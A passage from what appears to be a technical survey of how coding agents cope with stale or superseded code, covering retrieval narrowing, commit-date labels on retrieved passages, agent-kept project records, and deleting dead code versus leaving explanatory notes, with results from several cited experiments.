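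Part of the problem was that search results often repeated the same function, for example by listing its description and its body separately. Lu and colleagues gave each function a single place in the prompt and showed mainly the lines relevant to the task. The complete passage then reached the prompt in 63.7% of tasks, with 35.6% fewer tokens. They also report good results on two code-writing tests, but none of this addresses staleness. If the one passage a tool selects comes from an old commit, narrowing the search removes the newer code that could have shown that it was outdated.

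Users of Spotify's first coding agent chose its files with a search pattern. A broad pattern overwhelmed the context window, and a narrow one left out code the agent needed. Spotify now uses Claude Code for this work and gives it no code search or documentation tools. Users ask for one change at a time and put the relevant information in the prompt, so they have to spend time finding that information and writing long prompts. The company has used this setup for about 50 migrations, but it hasn't published a comparison with giving the agent broader access.

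### Labelling text with its commit

One proposed but untested remedy is for the harness to print the commit and date above each passage it retrieves, so that the agent can tell an old version of a function from the current one. Mohammadi and colleagues propose a harness that records the version of every fact an agent relies on and marks the fact as invalid when its source changes. In 300 simulated runs, their log always showed whether a fact was missing, was stale or had never reached the agent that needed it. The simulation did not use a language model, so it did not test whether an agent would use the labels.

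The labels would take few tokens, though the tool would have to store a commit for every passage in its index. Dates can also mislead, because if a developer reformats the whole project, even an abandoned file gets a recent date. Labels would probably need a written rule about which version to follow, like the sentence about precedence that worked for instruction files.

*StateHarness* (2026) has the agent keep its own records of the project and update them as the code changes. One record holds the current problem and the agent's working hypothesis in at most 200 characters, and the harness shows it to the agent before later decisions. The agent would therefore keep seeing a wrong hypothesis until it revised the record.

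### Removing dead code, and what deletion loses

Removing superseded code is the most direct remedy, because it works for every later session and every kind of agent. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, agents went back to their own defaults once the existing endpoints were gone. Those endpoints were working code, however, and no study appears to have removed dead code from real projects and then measured what agents wrote. The clean starts in *SWE-Residual* come closest, since they amount to deleting a flawed earlier attempt.

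Clean-up is hard to delegate, as the tasks described earlier showed. When agents are likely to guess wrong without the old text, correcting it works better than deleting it, as it did for stale instructions.

Deleting code can also delete the record of why it was abandoned. Suppose a team adds a cache to speed up logins, finds that it logs users out at random, and removes it. An agent can no longer copy the old code, but it may propose the same cache if it is later asked to speed up logins.

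The session in Pi shows how this can happen. In 6 of 15 runs without compaction, the agent raised the concern that intercepting the copy function would be impossible or fragile. It went ahead every time because its history also contained the answer to that concern. After compaction, agents raised the same concern without having the answer, and many gave up the plan. In KC and Budathoki's experiment, agents that received only files needed the most steps when they took over after a failed test, because the files didn't show what had failed or why the code had changed.

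Version control keeps deleted code and sometimes the reason it was deleted, but this helps only if the agent looks. In Woolford and Suzuki's word-for-word condition, agents could search their full history, including their earlier reasoning. They made 37 searches in 35 runs, but only 8 of those were about designs or decisions, so most agents never looked for this information. Six searches returned the original plan, and five of the six agents that received it kept to it.

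A team can avoid much of this loss by deleting the code and leaving a short note where an agent will see it, such as "We removed the login cache in May 2026 because it logged users out at random." The note gives the agent no code to copy, and the date and reason help a later reader judge whether the note still applies. Nobody has compared leaving such notes with deletion alone.

In the online shop example, the team has to keep migration 0014, but it can remove the SQL and leave such a note in the file. The test database would then lack `region_code`, like the production database, and the agent's new migration would fail in testing instead of in production.
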